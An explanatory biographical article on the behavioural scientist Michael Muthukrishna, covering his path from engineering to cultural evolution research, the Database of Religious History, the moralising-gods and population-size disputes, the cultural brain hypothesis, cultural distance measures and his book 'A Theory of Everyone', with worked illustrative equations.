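# Michael Muthukrishna: career, research and work on artificial intelligence

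## How did Michael Muthukrishna move from engineering to a chair in economic psychology?

Michael Muthukrishna (born 1987) is a behavioural scientist who studies how culture changes and how it lets large groups of people cooperate and innovate. As of late 2026, he holds two professorships, one in economic psychology at the London School of Economics (LSE) and one in psychology at New York University (NYU). He trained as an engineer and a psychologist in Queensland and earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. His LSE profile, *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*, also lists him as technical director of the Database of Religious History, chief science advisor to the AI start-up Electric Twin, and founder of several ventures, including the London School of Artificial Intelligence. He wrote *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), a book for general readers.

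### Queensland and the shower tap

Muthukrishna studied at the University of Queensland from 2005 to 2010 and earned bachelor's degrees in engineering and psychology. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Michael Muthukrishna* (2023), he said he combined the two to manage risk. Engineering promised a secure, well-paid career with international accreditation, but he doubted that it could answer the questions that preoccupied him. He therefore took economics, political science, biology, philosophy and psychology alongside calculus, discrete mathematics and machine learning, and psychology became his major.

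He traces those questions to the places he had lived. Sri Lanka, where he was born, left him wondering how Tamils and Sinhalese, who look so similar to outsiders, could be so divided. His childhood years in Botswana and Papua New Guinea made him wonder why Botswana was less corrupt than South Africa next door, and why Papua New Guinea was so much poorer and less peaceful than Australia. He was in London during the July 2005 bombings and was puzzled that British citizens had attacked other British citizens on behalf of people in countries they had barely visited.

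He learned a method for studying such questions through engineering. In UBC's *Michael Muthukrishna's quest to understand the human puzzle*, an interview from his years as an assistant professor, he recalled working in human factors, the application of psychology to engineering design, and doing research on smart-home technology. There he came across control theory, the mathematics of systems with feedback, in which the result of one action informs the next. Engineers apply it to people steering drones, rockets and cars. His own example was a person in the shower who turns the tap back and forth because the water temperature takes a while to change.

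Some invented numbers show why the delay matters. Suppose that the bather wants water at 38 degrees, that the tap stands at a setting which gives 28, and that each change of setting reaches the skin one moment late. The bather feels water 10 degrees too cold and turns the tap up by 10, to 38. The water on the skin is still at 28, so the bather turns the tap up by another 10, to 48. Hot water arrives, the bather turns the tap down twice for the same reason, and the setting is back at 28, where the cycle starts again. In symbols, if *s* is the setting and *k* the share of the felt error that the bather corrects each time, then

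*s*(next) = *s*(now) + *k* × (38 − *s*(one moment ago)).

With *k* = 1, the temperature swings between 28 and 48 forever. With *k* = ½, the setting goes through 28, 33, 38, 40.5, 40.5, 39.25 and 38, then settles close to the target. The delay and the strength of the response cause the swings, even though nobody in the story is irrational. The equation predicts the swings without any further facts about the bather.

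Muthukrishna began to think that the same mathematics might describe how people influence one another. If the tap is replaced by a second person, who is also adjusting to what the first just did, each becomes part of the other's feedback loop. He called these interactions "human-human interfaces" and hoped they could start a formal science of culture. He thought policies on immigration and multiculturalism rested on ideology. At the time, he believed this was partly because the science that should have informed them did not exist.

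Muthukrishna has given two slightly different but compatible accounts of why he gave up engineering, both years afterwards. In the UBC interview, he said he wanted to understand conflict between groups, especially the London bombings. He told Times Higher Education that he also wanted to apply an engineer's skills to challenges including the climate crisis. The control-theory idea comes from his account of group conflict.

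### What Henrich's programme added

Muthukrishna's move to Vancouver began with a web search. He thought he lacked the input to his system, the psychology underneath culture, so he searched for "Psychological Foundations of Culture" and found that Mark Schaller, a psychologist at UBC, had edited a book with that title. A work trip to the United States gave him a chance to visit. Schaller was on sabbatical and suggested that Muthukrishna meet his colleagues Joseph Henrich and Steven Heine. Muthukrishna described Henrich's research on cultural evolution as "a far richer version of what I had in mind".

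Three ideas made it richer: social learning, cultural evolution and dual inheritance theory. Social learning is acquiring knowledge or behaviour from other people rather than by trial and error. A child who sees an aunt soak a bitter root before cooking it can copy her without first getting ill from eating it unsoaked. Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, skills, norms and institutions vary, spread and last in a population whose members learn this way. Dual inheritance theory holds that people inherit both genes and culture, and that each shapes the evolution of the other. Dairy farming is the standard example. Herding is a cultural practice, but in populations that kept milk animals it favoured genes that let adults digest milk, and those genes in turn made herding more beneficial.

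The shower has one bather with a fixed target, and the engineer writes down the rule by which the bather corrects. In a society people take their targets from one another, and the rule itself needs explaining: whom do people copy, and why them? The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, who with Henrich did much to build dual inheritance theory, had been writing such rules as equations since the 1980s. One of their models describes conformity. If a share *p* of the population holds some belief, and people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority, the share in the next generation is

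*p*(next) = *p* + *D* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1),

where *D* is the strength of the conformity. With *D* at 0.5, a belief that 60 per cent hold rises to 62.4 per cent in one generation, and a belief that 40 per cent hold falls to 37.6. The output of each round is the input of the next, as with the tap, but the thing that changes is now a whole population. Dual inheritance theory also offers an account of where *D* comes from, because natural selection can favour brains that copy the majority when the majority tends to be right.

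As an undergraduate, Muthukrishna had read the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who convinced him that psychology needed an evolutionary basis. But their work lacked the mathematics he wanted, and he found their treatment of culture unpersuasive. At UBC he read Boyd, Richerson and Henrich and took classes with the evolutionary biologists Michael Doebeli and Michael Whitlock. He then noticed that the equations of control theory and those for predators and prey are, as he put it, basically the same. More hares feed more foxes, but only after a delay. By the time the foxes are numerous, the hares are already in decline, so both populations can swing like the temperature of the shower.

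Muthukrishna kept the systems approach but no longer believed he would have to found the science himself. He came to regard dual inheritance theory as the closest thing yet to a general theory of human behaviour. He thought it might do for psychology what the periodic table did for chemistry, which is a large ambition. The overlap in the mathematics shows that the same tools can describe both kinds of system, but testing whether a given model of culture is true requires data about people.

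### Mentors, the doctorate and the prizes

Muthukrishna earned a master's degree in psychology at UBC in 2012 and a PhD there in 2015. He names Henrich, Schaller and Heine as his key mentors. He and Henrich, a former aerospace engineer, both looked at the whole system first and went into the details as needed. He worked with Schaller on social networks, admired his writing and learned from him how academic life works. Heine, who wrote a textbook on cultural psychology, guided him through that field and listened to his wilder ideas. He also praised the department's statistics teaching for training students to understand their methods instead of treating them as a black box.

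His dissertation, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis and the Transmission and Evolution of Culture*, was about how human brains and social networks evolved. In 2016 it won the Distinguished Dissertation Award in the social sciences from the publisher ProQuest and the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of North American universities. According to *Dr. Michael Muthukrishna*, a Harvard University profile from his early years in London, this was the only such award for the social sciences in the United States and Canada. The Canadian Psychological Association also gave him a prize for the dissertation that year.

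His later honours were for his research as a young scientist. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different fields in long-running programmes, made him an Azrieli Global Scholar for 2021 to 2023. CIFAR's *Michael Muthukrishna* places him in its programme on boundaries, membership and belonging, and his publisher's author page, Hachette UK's *Michael Muthukrishna*, says the award is for outstanding early-career research. The Association for Psychological Science named him a Rising Star in 2021. He received an emerging scholar award from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology in 2022 and the Human Behavior and Evolution Society's early-career award in 2023.

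### Harvard, London and New York

After his doctorate, Muthukrishna spent 2015 as a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard's department of human evolutionary biology, and he was an associate of the department from 2016 to 2020. The LSE appointed him assistant professor in its department of psychological and behavioural science in 2016 and promoted him to associate professor in 2020. These dates come from the CV that Times Higher Education printed in November 2023, when he was still an associate professor.

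The date of his promotion to full professor is less certain. The notes to a January 2025 podcast episode, *Michael Muthukrishna (Laws of Life)* (2025), call him a professor of economic psychology, which suggests he was promoted around 2024, though podcast hosts use "professor" loosely. LSE's *Professor Michael Muthukrishna*, an undated profile from before the New York appointment, is firmer evidence. It gives his full title and says he directed the department's PhD programme.

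According to the October 2025 notes to the Beauty at Work podcast episode *The Laws of Life with Michael Muthukrishna*, he would be Professor of Psychology at NYU from January 2026 while keeping a joint chair at the LSE. His current LSE profile gives his title as Professor of Economic Psychology at both universities. Muthukrishna also advertised for doctoral students to start at NYU in September 2026. An NYU job notice, *Postdoctoral Associate (Levine/Muthukrishna Lab)*, places his laboratory in the psychology department, where he and the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine were hiring jointly for work on cultural evolution and AI safety. Some older pages still online list him as an assistant professor, his title before 2020, or as an associate professor, his title before he became a full professor.

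### The Database of Religious History

Muthukrishna has worked on the Database of Religious History for almost his whole career. It is a free online collection of what scholars know about past and present religions, in a form that a computer can analyse. He told UBC that he developed it as a side project during his PhD. The money came from a larger $3 million study of religion and morality which, according to UBC's *Bringing Big Data to Religious History*, Edward Slingerland and colleagues ran from 2012 to 2018. Slingerland, a UBC scholar of early Chinese thought, directs the database, M. Willis Monroe has served as associate director, and Muthukrishna is technical director.

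*The Database of Religious History (DRH)* (Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna, 2023) explains how the database works. An expert, usually at least an advanced graduate student in the field, chooses a religious group, place or text and gives it a range of dates and an area on a map. The expert then answers a long questionnaire about beliefs, practices and institutions. Most questions allow four answers: yes, no, "field doesn't know" and "I don't know". An answer can apply to elites, religious specialists or ordinary people, and it can have its own dates and map where the practice varied. One of more than thirty editors reviews each entry before publication. In February 2023 the database held 1,000 entries from 488 experts, and by that November its team had counted more than a quarter of a million data points.

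Ideas from cultural evolution shaped the database's design. Older collections such as the Ethnographic Atlas treat a "society" as one unit and usually record it at a single point in time. Slingerland and colleagues used the trait, a belief or practice with a place and a date, as the basic unit because people belong to several overlapping groups at once. Their example is a Buddhist with animist practices who also shares traits with fellow Californians. The database also preserves disagreements between scholars. A search for "Paul" brings up five entries on the early Jesus movement around the apostle, with different names, maps and dates, and the analyst decides how to weigh them.

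Because the editors rely on experts, coverage grows where specialists volunteer, which may not be where an analyst would want it. The editors therefore also recruit scholars to fill gaps. As of December 2022, assistants or students had produced about a quarter of the entries. The assistants had drafted theirs from a scholar's publications or from secondary literature, and the students had completed theirs under supervision.

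Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the first phase through Slingerland's 2012 grant. In 2017 the Templeton Religion Trust awarded Slingerland and Muthukrishna $2.4 million over three years. The John Templeton Foundation then gave $4.8 million. LSE's *The Database of Religious History receives grant from John Templeton Foundation* names Slingerland and Muthukrishna as the project's leaders, while the 2023 paper lists Slingerland and Monroe as the holders of the foundation's grant for 2021 to 2024. Both can be right, because leading a project and holding its grant are different roles.

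### The dispute over moralising gods

Muthukrishna and the rest of the database's leadership also took part in a public argument over Seshat, a rival databank that records history by political unit. In 2019 a team led by the Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse published a study in *Nature* that used Seshat to test the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies grow large and complex. Across 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, the team found instead that moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019), a Keio University press release, described religious belief as "a consequence, not a cause" of large-scale societies.

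Muthukrishna co-wrote the reply with fourteen others. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61 per cent of the data points on moralising gods were missing, mostly for smaller populations. Whitehouse's team had entered these unknowns as absence of belief. In an invented example, a region has ten centuries of records, with nothing known about its gods for the first six and moralising gods attested in the last four. If "unknown" becomes "no", the belief seems to begin in the seventh century. If the society grew large at about the time its records improved, growth will appear to come before the gods, whatever people had believed earlier. In the preprint of their critique, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim's group used only the known values, and then tried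 standard statistical methods for filling gaps. Both approaches reversed the order, placing moralising gods before the rise in complexity.

A member of Whitehouse's team answered within days in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, rejecting the claim that a corrected analysis overturned the result. The team nevertheless retracted the *Nature* paper in July 2021. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions, but the team said that two corrected analyses confirmed its findings. In 2022 the team published a revised paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, using an expanded database. It maintains that correcting the errors does not significantly change the main findings.

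The critics won the argument about method, since the authors withdrew the paper in response. The historical question is harder to settle because most of the values for small societies are missing, so any ordering, including the critics' reversed one, depends on what the analyst assumes about them. The critics also had a stake in the dispute. Four of the fifteen worked on the Database of Religious History, and others, including Henrich and the psychologist Ara Norenzayan, had helped to develop the Big Gods hypothesis that the *Nature* paper claimed to refute.

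## What has his research found about how knowledge accumulates and how cultures differ?

Muthukrishna's work on knowledge builds on a model that Henrich published in 2004 to explain why isolated populations can lose skills. The usual example is Tasmania, where technology appears to have become simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, explain the logic. Learners copy the most skilled person they can find, and most of them fall short. A few do better than the person they copied, by luck or a good guess, and the next generation copies the best of those. If a typical learner ends up *α* below the demonstrator, if *β* measures how widely the results scatter, and if *N* people try, the expected change in the best skill from one generation to the next is

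change = −*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*).

If *α* = 4 and *β* = 1, in invented units, the best skill falls by about 0.4 each generation with 20 learners and rises by about 1.2 with 100. Below the break-even point of about 31 people, a craft decays even though everyone is trying to copy the best practitioner.

### Chains of learners in the laboratory

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman, Vlad Vasilescu and Henrich tested this prediction on people. They built chains in which each "generation" of participants learned a task from the one before. Some participants could learn from five predecessors and others from only one.

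The first experiment used an unfamiliar image-editing program. Over ten generations, participants with five demonstrators became steadily better at it, while those with one did not improve. The five-demonstrator condition had five learners per generation, 50 in total. The second experiment tested the loss of skill, starting with people trained as experts in tying complex knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but it fell faster and further among learners who could watch only one person. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five demonstrators outperformed every participant with one. Learners mostly copied the best demonstrator but also borrowed from the next best.

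Nature reported the study together with one by Maxime Derex and colleagues, who had also found that larger groups were better at keeping and improving cultural knowledge. The two papers appeared online on the same day, and Muthukrishna and Henrich later cited the coincidence, with some amusement, as a case of simultaneous invention.

A learner with five demonstrators gets more instruction as well as more variety, so the design does not show which of the two helped. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 article on such experiments, describes a study that separated them. People learned better from two demonstrators seen once each than from one demonstrator seen twice, which suggests that variety matters in itself. A review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, notes that laboratory "micro-societies" generally have the weakness that they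 may not resemble real ones. In the knot-tying experiment, for example, each generation was one short session. The experiments do show that access to more people can cause skill to accumulate, which a correlation between population and technology cannot show.

### The cultural brain hypothesis

The experiments depended on a species that is already good at copying. In his dissertation, Muthukrishna proposed the cultural brain hypothesis to explain how such a species could evolve. According to this hypothesis, brains grew larger because they store and manage adaptive knowledge, information that helps an animal survive or reproduce. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), which he wrote with Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Henrich, presents the idea as a mathematical model and a computer simulation.

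The model assumes that a larger brain needs more calories, is harder to birth and takes longer to develop, but can hold more knowledge, which improves an animal's chances of surviving or having offspring. The knowledge can be about food, predators, tools or other animals. This range of subjects is the main difference from the better-known social brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew mainly to handle the complications of group life.

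The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have tiny brains and no knowledge and never copy others. One cycle goes as follows.

In the model's birth stage, groups with more knowledge can support more members. Within a group, knowledgeable individuals are more likely to become parents, and a parameter sets the size of this advantage. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size, tendency to copy, tendency to copy adults other than the parent, and ability to pick out knowledgeable adults. Mutations sometimes alter these traits.

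In the model, a newborn either copies its parent or learns alone. Suppose its brain has size 50 and individual learning fills 70 per cent of a brain on average, so that it would acquire about 35 units of knowledge alone. If copying preserves 90 per cent of what the parent knows, a parent with 20 units passes on about 18, and a parent with 45 passes on about 40. Copying is therefore better than learning alone only when the parent already knows enough. In a second round, which represents a longer childhood, the young animal can learn alone again or copy an adult who is not its parent.

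**Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group and takes its knowledge along.

**Selection.** An individual with brain size *b* and knowledge *a* dies before reproducing with probability

*d* = (*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−*λa*/*b*),

where *λ* is the survival value of knowledge in that environment. An empty brain of size 50 carries a 25 per cent risk of death. If the brain is full and *λ* is 1, the risk drops to about 9 per cent. The survivors become the next parents.

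Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the cycle for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human ancestry, under many combinations of settings. They treated each outcome as a species and compared the correlations across these simulated species with those biologists had measured in primates.

| Correlation between | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Real primates |
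|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for shared ancestry) |
| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The first row is the model's best result. The program does not link brain size directly to group size. The link emerges because knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups hold more knowledge to copy. This could explain why biologists find the correlation in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores, which copy less.

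The match is much poorer for the juvenile period. In the simulation, the positive correlations appear only when the sample includes species that, like humans, rely almost entirely on copying. Among species that rely on it moderately, where the authors place chimpanzees and capuchins, the correlation between brain size and juvenile period is about zero, but in real primates it is strong. The authors call the comparison imperfect because their second round of learning corresponds more closely to adolescence, which is rare outside humans, than to the whole juvenile period. All four primate correlations were known before they built the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

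The authors call their account of the human case the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis. In a few runs of the model, growing knowledge favoured larger brains that were better at copying and storing it, and those brains let still more knowledge build up. The authors counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone.

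Accurate copying mattered most for this take-off. When the simulation began with animals that already copied, cumulative culture evolved under many settings once copying preserved more than about 85 per cent of the demonstrator's knowledge. When it began with animals that learned alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be nearly perfect. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, since someone had to produce the first knowledge worth copying, and knowledge had to bring enough benefit in their environment to support a large brain. Reproduction had to be fairly equal too. If a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations quickly evolved large brains filled by individual learning, lost the variation from which copying could spread, and often died out.

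These narrow conditions would explain why many animals copy but only humans have built up technology that no individual could reinvent. Markov and Markov (2020) also found such a feedback loop plausible in a separate simulation, described in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*. Neither simulation can establish that human brains actually grew this way, and Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that competition or the demands of large groups may have enlarged them before the take-off began.

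### The collective brain

In their 2016 paper, Muthukrishna and Henrich apply the same reasoning to inventions. They describe a society as a collective brain, in which innovations come from many people learning from one another, much as thoughts come from many connected neurons. New ideas arise through lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. How fast they arise depends on three things in Henrich's equation. Sociality, meaning the number of people and how well they are connected, corresponds to *N*. More accurate copying, or transmission fidelity, makes *α* smaller. More variety in what people do and believe makes *β* larger.

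In the earlier example, 20 people were losing skill at a rate of 0.4 a generation. If better teaching cuts *α* from 4 to 3, the same 20 people gain about 0.6 a generation instead. If more variety raises *β* from 1 to 1.2, they gain about 0.3. More variety also produces more failures, but these do little harm as long as learners can recognise the successes and copy them.

Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanised rubber shows how an invention can depend on both accident and social contact. Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and saw that it became tougher instead of melting. He understood why this mattered because he had learned about the rubber industry's problems at the Roxbury India Rubber Company. Someone without that connection to the industry might have thrown the spoiled rubber away.

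In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna put the point more bluntly: "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." The paper does not dismiss individual ability, but it argues that much of what intelligence tests measure is culturally acquired. It cites a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Researchers estimated that each extra year raised IQ by 3.7 points. This is good evidence that schooling raises scores, but much weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that differences in IQ between countries largely reflect the size and connectedness of their societies. The paper acknowledges that this larger claim is controversial.

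Their evidence on invention is also uneven. They rely heavily on famous cases and say that nobody has systematically measured how often inventions come from accident or recombination. Their new statistical test covered 11 European languages. Those with more speakers tended to match word length to information more efficiently, keeping predictable words short. The correlation was 0.83, and 0.77 after they allowed for the languages' common ancestry. They called the result preliminary, which is appropriate for a sample of 11.

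More connection does not always help, because if everyone can see everyone else, they may all copy the same solution and stop exploring. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point. In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022), Muthukrishna, Robin Schimmelpfennig, Layla Razek and Eric Schnell argue that people who think differently have the most to offer one another but also find it harder to communicate and coordinate. A chemist and a potter may together find a glaze that neither would have found alone, provided they can first understand each other's terms. On this account, diversity helps innovation only where people have some way of bridging their differences.

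### The dispute over population size

If Henrich's equation describes real societies, larger populations should have richer and more complex toolkits. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues disputed this claim in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the models produce the effect only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts it. Muthukrishna and eight other researchers replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016).

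The evidence from real societies is mixed. Michelle Kline, who also signed the reply, and Robert Boyd had found that Oceanic islands with larger populations and more outside contact had more tools, and more complex ones. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues had also found some support in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), where population size predicted both the number and the complexity of food-getting tools among 40 farming and herding groups. They noted that earlier tests had given conflicting results. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* lists other influences that researchers have proposed on the size of a society's repertoire: mobility, the resources people use and how quickly their environment changes.

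Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Henrich's equation depends on how many people a learner can draw on, which a census does not measure. A small island whose canoes regularly visit its neighbours may have more useful teachers than a large population scattered across isolated valleys. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, a 2022 analysis, found that the relevant number can fall well below the census figure when many people learn from one person, and that the shape of the social network can raise or lower it. According to *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, models also differ in whether they define complexity by how useful a trait is, how hard it is to copy or how many parts it has.

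Distinguishing population size from how connected people are is a fair defence of the theory, and the laboratory experiments varied connection directly. The distinction also makes the theory harder to test on the past, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people a toolmaker knew. There is therefore good evidence that access to other people helps skills accumulate, but not that population explains particular episodes such as the Tasmanian losses.

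### Measuring the distance between cultures

Variety is one of the three influences on innovation, but the collective brain papers had no common scale for how much societies differ. Psychologists had a related problem. In 2010 Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan pointed out that most psychological research had studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, for which they coined the acronym WEIRD. Researchers who wanted to know whether a finding held elsewhere had no systematic way to choose a sufficiently different country. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (2020) provided a method for doing so. Muthukrishna wrote it with Adrian Bell, who had earlier applied the same method to neighbouring countries, and with Henrich, Cameron Curtin, Alexander Gedranovich, Jason McInerney and Braden Thue.

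They borrowed the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how far two populations have separated. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance:

*F* = *σ*²(between) / *σ*²(total).

Geneticists measure variance in the versions of a gene. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a version of it. A score of zero means two countries give the same answers in the same proportions, and a score of one means everyone within each country agrees but the two countries give opposite answers.

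If 80 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another of equal size answer yes to a question, the average is 60 per cent. Each country differs from that average by 0.2, so the variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an average of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The index is therefore 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. If the same share of people in each country says yes to a second question, the index for that question is 0, and the distance between the countries over both questions is the mean of the two indices, about 0.08.

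The index also detects differences that don't show up in averages. If everyone in one country answers "neither" and people in another split evenly between "agree" and "disagree", the average answer is the same in both, but the index is 0.6 because the answers are distributed differently. Older measures that compare national averages, such as Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, would miss this difference.

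The team used World Values Survey data collected from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. The survey asks representative samples about topics such as family, religion and politics. These are some of the results.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
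| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Japan and China, the usual choices for comparison with the West, are far from the extreme on the American scale. Two countries can be equally far from a third without resembling each other. Sweden and Colombia, for example, are at similar distances from both the United States and China, but 0.261 apart. Regions within a country differ too, with a mean distance of 0.11 between regions in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. The distances can be ranked, but 0.2 does not mean twice as different as 0.1.

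Distance from the United States predicted several other measures. More distant countries tended to be less individualistic (a correlation of −0.51), to have fewer voluntary blood donors (−0.50), and to have diplomats in New York who left more parking tickets unpaid (0.40). Distance from China predicted much less. The authors suggested that Americans may be psychologically unusual, that Western researchers may have chosen to study the traits that set their own societies apart, or both.

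The measure relies on survey answers, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do. Because people in some cultures favour extreme answers, the team merged "strongly agree" with "agree", which also erased real differences in strength of feeling. The survey's designers chose the questions, and its coverage of Africa and the Middle East was thin. The results do not depend much on any particular question, though. When the team randomly dropped half of them, the new distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with the originals, and those from China at 0.87. This test cannot detect a bias that runs through the whole survey.

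Other researchers have used the tool. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a reanalysis of a large project that repeated psychology experiments in many countries, updated the distances with survey data up to 2017. Muthukrishna suggested in Nautilus' *The cultural distances between us* that the distances might help predict where trade relationships and coalitions break down. He later applied the measure to language models.

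*The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a 2025 review of research on organisations, uses a country's cultural distance from the United States as a score for how WEIRD it is. This use is more doubtful. The 2020 paper allowed it as a rough substitute, but its own figures place Norway, which is Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, further from the United States than Zambia.

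## What does "A Theory of Everyone" argue, and how well does it hold up?

Muthukrishna and Henrich argued to scientists for a general theory of human behaviour in *A problem in theory* (2019). In *A Theory of Everyone* (2023), Muthukrishna made the case to general readers and extended the theory to energy, inequality, taxation and government.

### Why psychology might need a theory

The 2019 paper is about psychology's replication crisis. When researchers repeat published experiments, many of the results, by some accounts as many as half, fail to reappear. The usual remedies are larger samples and pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data. Muthukrishna and Henrich support both but think a deeper problem is that psychology lacks a general theory to check results against. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, physicists immediately suspected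 a mistake, because the result contradicted a theory that had explained so much else. But when psychologists tested whether students walk more slowly after being reminded of old people, no general theory would have been contradicted if the students had walked faster. Researchers can judge whether such a result is surprising only by their own intuitions, which usually come from a WEIRD society.

Their main example is conformity. Psychologists had known since the 1950s that people often go along with a majority, and had run hundreds of experiments on when they do. Dual inheritance theorists asked which ways of learning natural selection would favour. Their models predicted the disproportionate copying of majorities that Boyd and Richerson had put into equations, and the 2019 paper draws it as an S-shaped curve:

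Pr(copying) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*b* − *c*))).

Here *b* is the share of people who already do something, *c* is the share at which a newcomer is equally likely to copy it or not, and *α* is the strength of conformity. With two options, *c* is 0.5. If *α* is 10, a value chosen for illustration, a newcomer copies a 60 per cent majority 73 per cent of the time. The models also predict that *c* falls as the number of options grows. Sixty per cent agreement on one of six statistics programs is a stronger signal than the same agreement on one of two, because it is less likely to arise by chance. Experiments confirmed the pattern, but *c* was higher than predicted because the model had left out people's prior expectations.

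The theory's most impressive prediction was about climate. In models from the 1980s, genes adapt a species best when its environment hardly changes, and trial and error works best when the environment changes constantly. Learning from elders works best in between, when what grandparents know is still useful. Ice cores later showed that humans evolved in a period with this intermediate variability. But other animals lived through the same climate, and Muthukrishna told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone* that something else must have started human culture. He suspects walking upright, which freed the hands for tools and gestures, but he has no model of this.

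These examples show that formal theory can produce sharper predictions. They are weaker evidence that a lack of theory causes failed replications. The paper notes that behavioural economics replicates slightly better than psychology, but economists have stricter statistical habits as well as formal models, and the comparison cannot show which of these explains the difference. A formal model with poor assumptions can also make precise but wrong predictions. In a published reply, Hastings and co-authors agreed that theory helps a science accumulate knowledge. LSE's announcement, *A mathematical theory might explain human behaviour* (2019), went further and suggested that the theory might reorganise the social sciences as Darwin's had reorganised biology. The paper itself offers dual inheritance theory as one candidate and invites others.

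### The four laws

The book sets out four "laws of life". In a Sydney lecture, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *A Theory of Everyone* (2024), Muthukrishna described them as lenses for understanding the world and said they don't have the standing of Newton's laws.

Under the law of energy, available energy limits how much life can exist and how complex a society can be. Fire let people get more calories from food, farming captured more sunlight, and coal and oil released sunlight stored over millions of years. Quillette's *Destiny of Earth* (2023), a favourable review, repeats the book's claim that a kilogram of coal releases ten times the energy of an hour's work by a powerful horse. That is about right, since one horsepower sustained for an hour is 2.7 megajoules and a kilogram of good coal holds 24 to 30 megajoules.

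According to the law of innovation, living things and societies find ways to do more with the energy they have, which lowers the "efficiency floor". Muthukrishna calls the room between this floor and the energy ceiling the space of the possible. The floor cannot fall forever. He points out that LED lamps are already close to the limit of efficiency, so better lighting can save little more energy.

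Under the law of cooperation, people work in groups of the size that gives each member the best return. In a made-up example, a hunter alone catches rabbits worth 2,000 calories a day, while five hunters together catch a stag worth 50,000, or 10,000 each. Twenty hunters catch the same stag and get only 2,500 each, so groups of five form. If stags become so scarce that five hunters catch one only every sixth day, each gets about 1,700 calories a day and would do better alone, even though the hunters are no less friendly than before.

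The law of evolution explains how people find these arrangements without planning them. People try many things, and others copy what works. In an experiment that Muthukrishna often describes, an adult pokes a stick into the top of a box, which does nothing, and then into the side, which releases a reward. When the box is transparent, chimpanzees skip the useless step, but children copy both steps. Copying without understanding wastes a step here, but it lets people inherit techniques that none of them could have worked out.

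The laws can reinforce one another. More energy supports larger groups, larger groups innovate faster, as in the collective brain, and some of their innovations unlock more energy. This process can also reverse when populations grow until they have used up the surplus, new energy becomes harder to get, and the returns from large-scale cooperation fall. People then rely on family, friends, ethnic group or religion. Muthukrishna compares this to a bus queue, where people grumble about queue-jumpers but wait if a bus comes every five minutes, and fight if one comes every hour. He expects old divisions of class, region and ethnicity to open in the same way, and thinks even a perceived slowdown can be enough.

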